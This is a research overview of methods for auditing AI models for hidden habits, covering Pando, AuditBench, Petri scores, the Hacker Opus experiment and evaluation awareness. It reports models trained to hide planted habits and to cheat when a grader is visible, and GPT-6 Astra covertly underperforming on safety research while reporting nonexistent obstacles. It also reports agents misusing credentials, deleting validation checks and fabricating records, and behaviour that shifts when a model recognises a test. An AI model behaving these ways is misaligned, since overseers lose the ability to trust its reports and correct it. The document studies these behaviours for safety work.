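They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, to answer yes or no according to a decision tree. Each input lists ten fields, and the tree's depth is the number of fields it uses, from one to four. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. One tree of depth 3 leads to yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give their true rule as the reason for each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason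 that mentioned none of the fields in the rule, and the rest were not trained to explain their answers.

Each test went as follows:

1. Record the trained model's answers to 100 new inputs.
2. Show GPT-5.1 ten of these inputs with their answers, and in most conditions the output of one tool for the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it thinks the model follows.
3. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to the other 90 inputs.
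4. Count how often its predictions match the model's answers.

The black-box tool makes the model begin its reply with its answer and the word "because", then passes on the next ten tokens. Among the white-box tools, gradients measure how much a small change to each field would shift the balance between yes and no, and relevance patching refines this method. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can label, and circuit tracing shows how such features influence one another.

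| What the investigator had besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
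| No language model, only a vote among decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model for its reason worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were faithful. When they were absent or misleading, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points over the examples alone, and plain gradients raised it by about 3. The other white-box tools did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients track which fields drive the decision, while the other readouts mostly reflect which field the model is reading and that field's value.

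The vote among decision trees did nearly as well as relevance patching, the best white-box tool in this experiment, without access to the parameters. A program collects decision trees that fit all ten examples and lets them vote on each new input. Its only advantage is the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree, but someone auditing a real model would rarely know the form of the rule in advance.

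No method worked well on the more complicated rules. For models without explanations, accuracy with relevance patching fell from 97% at depth 1 to 61% at depth 4. Always giving the more common answer at depth 4 would score between 50% and 60%. A full tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six of them untested.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For an ideal investigator,

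0 ≤ accuracy(D, V, W) − accuracy(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is mutual information in nats. If the tool's output provides 0.01 nats of information beyond the examples and the explanation, it can raise accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, the tool has nothing to add. An ideal investigator never gets worse with more information, but a real one can, because irrelevant output is a distraction.

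### Hidden habits in a larger model

A rule about ten fields is easy to score but unlike most of what auditors look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 broader habits in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country. Some models learned their habit from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed their habits when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained them to imitate evasive replies, and a stronger one also penalised disclosure. Combining the two ways of planting each of the 14 habits with the two ways of hiding it gave 56 models.

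The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted habit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with three black-box tools. These make the model continue raw text outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with words supplied by the investigator. The tools made no difference when Haiku wrote the prompts itself, but when another model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the outputs, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively.

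White-box tools did worse. On models trained on documents with the milder method of hiding, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations they changed little, and on the best-hidden habits they often made the investigator less successful. Steering the activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3% across all models.

This is good evidence that varied prompts help, but weaker evidence that activations are uninformative. Several of the white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the habit, whereas the best black-box tools used prompts written for the investigation. White-box tools might also do better with those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that Haiku often failed to make use of good evidence because it used some tools too little, could not tell signal from noise, or could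 not work out the right guess from what it saw. The tools might rank differently with a stronger investigator.

The average also hides large differences between habits. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who uses only one method will therefore tend to find one kind of habit more often than others.

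### Scores that depend on the auditor

In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates the tools and tries to bring out a given behaviour in the target model. Judge models then score the behaviour from 1 to 10. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026) tested how much the score depends on what the auditor has read. They gave the auditor either a real codebase as inspiration or transcripts of the target taking a related test. The scores below are for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Each score is the average of about 20 audits.

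| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target, Grok 4.5, scored from 1.3 to 9.1 depending on the auditor and the material the auditor had. The transcripts seem to have taught the auditor little about the target, because most of their effect remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test. The abstract presumably gave the auditor a better idea of how to provoke cheating. With differently worded instructions, the transcripts had no effect, while a collection of codebases still lowered the score in three of the four pairs. Neither kind of material had a consistent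 effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the codebase. It may have limited how much the auditor invented, or it may have made the scenario more realistic, and models may cheat less when a task looks real. The judges' ratings of realism rose clearly only in the two pairs where reward hacking fell most, which fits the second explanation. But reward hacking also had the most room to fall in those pairs. On either explanation, a Petri score depends on the auditor and the material as well as the target, so comparing two models fairly requires keeping the auditor and material fixed.

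### How natural a planted habit is

Zhong and colleagues defend artificial rules by arguing that methods that fail in a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This argument supports their negative results better than their positive ones, because a method that finds a planted rule may still miss a habit that nobody designed. In AuditBench, the best tool found the planted habit in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on demonstrations and with the tougher method of hiding the habit. If the way researchers plant a habit matters this much, habits that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted habit.

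Researchers can get closer to natural conditions by planting the cause of a habit and letting the habit emerge. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment of this kind at Anthropic. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, to see what faulty tasks do to a model. Their model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such requests if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. An investigator would have to think of testing that condition to discover the habit.

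### Two procedures for one function

Even if a rule predicts every answer a model gives, the model may compute those answers in another way. For example, one way to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n is to keep a running total, which for n = 5 goes 1, 3, 6, 10, 15. Another is to use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which for n = 5 means multiplying 5 by 6 and halving the result to get 15. The two methods agree for every n, so no number of correct answers can show which one a model uses.

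Other features of the model's behaviour might indicate whether it keeps a running total. A running total takes more steps as n grows, so traces that lengthen in proportion to n would favour that interpretation. More steps also mean more chances for error, so a model using a running total should make more mistakes as n grows.

Editing the trace can provide stronger evidence if the edit changes a value that only one of the procedures uses. For example, if the trace for n = 5 has reached a running total of 6, the researcher can change it to 7 and let the model continue. A model that relies on the total will go on to 11 and then 16. A model that writes out running totals but gets its answer by applying the formula in its activations will still answer 15. A model that notices and corrects the error will also answer 15, so an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. Replacing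 the trace with dots would show only whether the model can do the sum without writing out the steps.

Edits like these cannot show how a model produces an individual written step. When a model writes that 5 × 6 = 30, it may have recalled the product or worked it out, and no change to the text can show which. To find out, a researcher would have to examine or alter the activations.

If two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour on every possible input, the difference between them matters only to someone who wants to repair the model or predict how further training will change it. More often, explanations agree only on the inputs that researchers happened to test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand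 end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Researchers can settle this case from behaviour alone by moving the coin and seeing whether the agent goes to it or still runs right.

With a language model's motives, it is much harder to think of the equivalent of moving the coin. OpenAI's researchers noticed that, when working on safety research, GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Most of the traces from the original sessions showed no obvious decision to underperform.

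The gap could come from deliberate sabotage. Marcus Williams, who presented the results, prefers the simpler explanation that the model finds the tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation but doesn't rule out sabotage, because the instruction would also give a saboteur an excuse. Whichever explanation is right, the gap is a solid behavioural finding and would slow down safety research.

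### What 10,000 clean trials allow

Sampling can also miss a behaviour altogether. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with zero cases, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 trials, its true rate could still be about 0.03%. At that rate, it would occur 3,000 times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations a day. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes about three million trials in which the behaviour never appears.

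Even this limit is too low for most experiments. Rollouts from the same prompt are not independent trials of how the model behaves across prompts. If the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, 100 rollouts from each of 100 prompts amount to only 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%. The judge reading the outputs may also miss cases, and if it detects only half of them, the limit doubles, to 0.06% for 10,000 independent trials.

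The calculation also covers only inputs like those in the sample. Hacker Opus could have behaved well on ten thousand ordinary requests that never mentioned grading, and the limit would have applied only to such requests. Taking more samples from the same source doesn't solve this problem.

Auditors therefore also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes this adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and the monitoring of models in training and use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which have a large computing budget, found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a behaviour exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary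 use, because auditors choose inputs they think are likely to provoke a failure.

### Tests that models recognise

Test prompts may also differ from real use because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had nine models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests. The experiment measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, but evaluation awareness is a concern mainly when models recognise a test unprompted and then act differently.

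In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' attempts at a test of whether an agent respects warnings with comparable moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, the models voiced a suspicion in their traces that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use.

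All six models did worse on this test when they noticed it was a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry that noticing makes models behave better. The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted attack has a fairly good reason to ignore it. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred in its trace that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

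These two rates alone would not show that the inference caused the failure, since a confusing scenario could produce both. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed the prompt. Telling the model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but naming the correct objective and naming the incorrect one shifted its success substantially in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that the objective the model assumes affects its success. The size of the gap between test and use is less certain, because they could only approximately match test items with real cases.

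In other tests, recognising the test makes models look better. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, removed signs of test awareness from the trace, covert misconduct became more common, and when they added such signs, it became less common. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card with a similar white-box result, in which suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased a Claude model's misbehaviour. Recognition can therefore bias a test in either direction, and correcting for it requires measuring its effect on the behaviour in question.

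OpenAI's rates cover only suspicions that the model wrote down. To look for unwritten ones, Anthropic built natural language autoencoders, which consist of two networks. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains them together to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

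The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a version of the blackmail scenario, refused to blackmail the engineer, gave ethical reasons and never mentioned a test, but that these readings included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". It also reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, the readings indicated that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of cases, though in most of the evaluations it almost never said so.

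These readings get the general topic right about 64% of the time, but specific details such as numbers only 24% of the time, because a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. Finding out how many of the apparent recognitions are false alarms would require comparing them with readings from ordinary conversations. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a model believed a situation was real just because its trace contains no doubts about it.

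Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the 43% is a reason to distrust the audit but doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than it looked. Redwood Research is even more sceptical of tests for hidden capabilities, because a model that recognises such a test might deliberately do badly without anyone noticing.

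OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic, but according to Infobae, the company expects to have to keep updating them, because a setting that one generation of models treats as real may look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can fail if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. An outsider can at least repeat the easier half of Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, which is to describe the same test in several ways and see whether the result depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

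### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internals and to outside material such as its training data and documentation. The experiments with planted answers only partly support the claim about internals. In Pando, the best white-box tool added a few percentage points, and only when the model did not explain itself faithfully. In AuditBench, the most successful tools were black-box.

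But customers of closed models mostly cannot use those black-box tools, which require control over the chat format or the start of the reply. AuditBench's investigator failed in almost two-thirds of its runs when it had no extra tools, and an outside auditor limited to ordinary chat is in the same position. Giving such an auditor more control over the chat format and the start of the reply would help a great deal without exposing the model's parameters.

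Some findings did depend on access to a model's internals. In one auditing experiment that The Decoder describes, investigators with natural language autoencoders found the underlying cause of a model's planted fault in 12% of runs, while those limited to conversation or sparse autoencoders essentially never did. Natural language autoencoders also revealed cases where a model recognised a test without saying so. They are newer than most of the tools in Pando and AuditBench, so the tools available at the time may partly explain why white-box access helped only modestly in those studies.

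Material outside the model has been at least as useful. Without records of real use, Hsu and Arnesen could not have discovered that their test understated the models' performance. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and internal readings suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. These readings led Anthropic's researchers to guess that some training examples paired English prompts with replies in other languages, and they confirmed this by finding those examples in the data.

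In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations this broader access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
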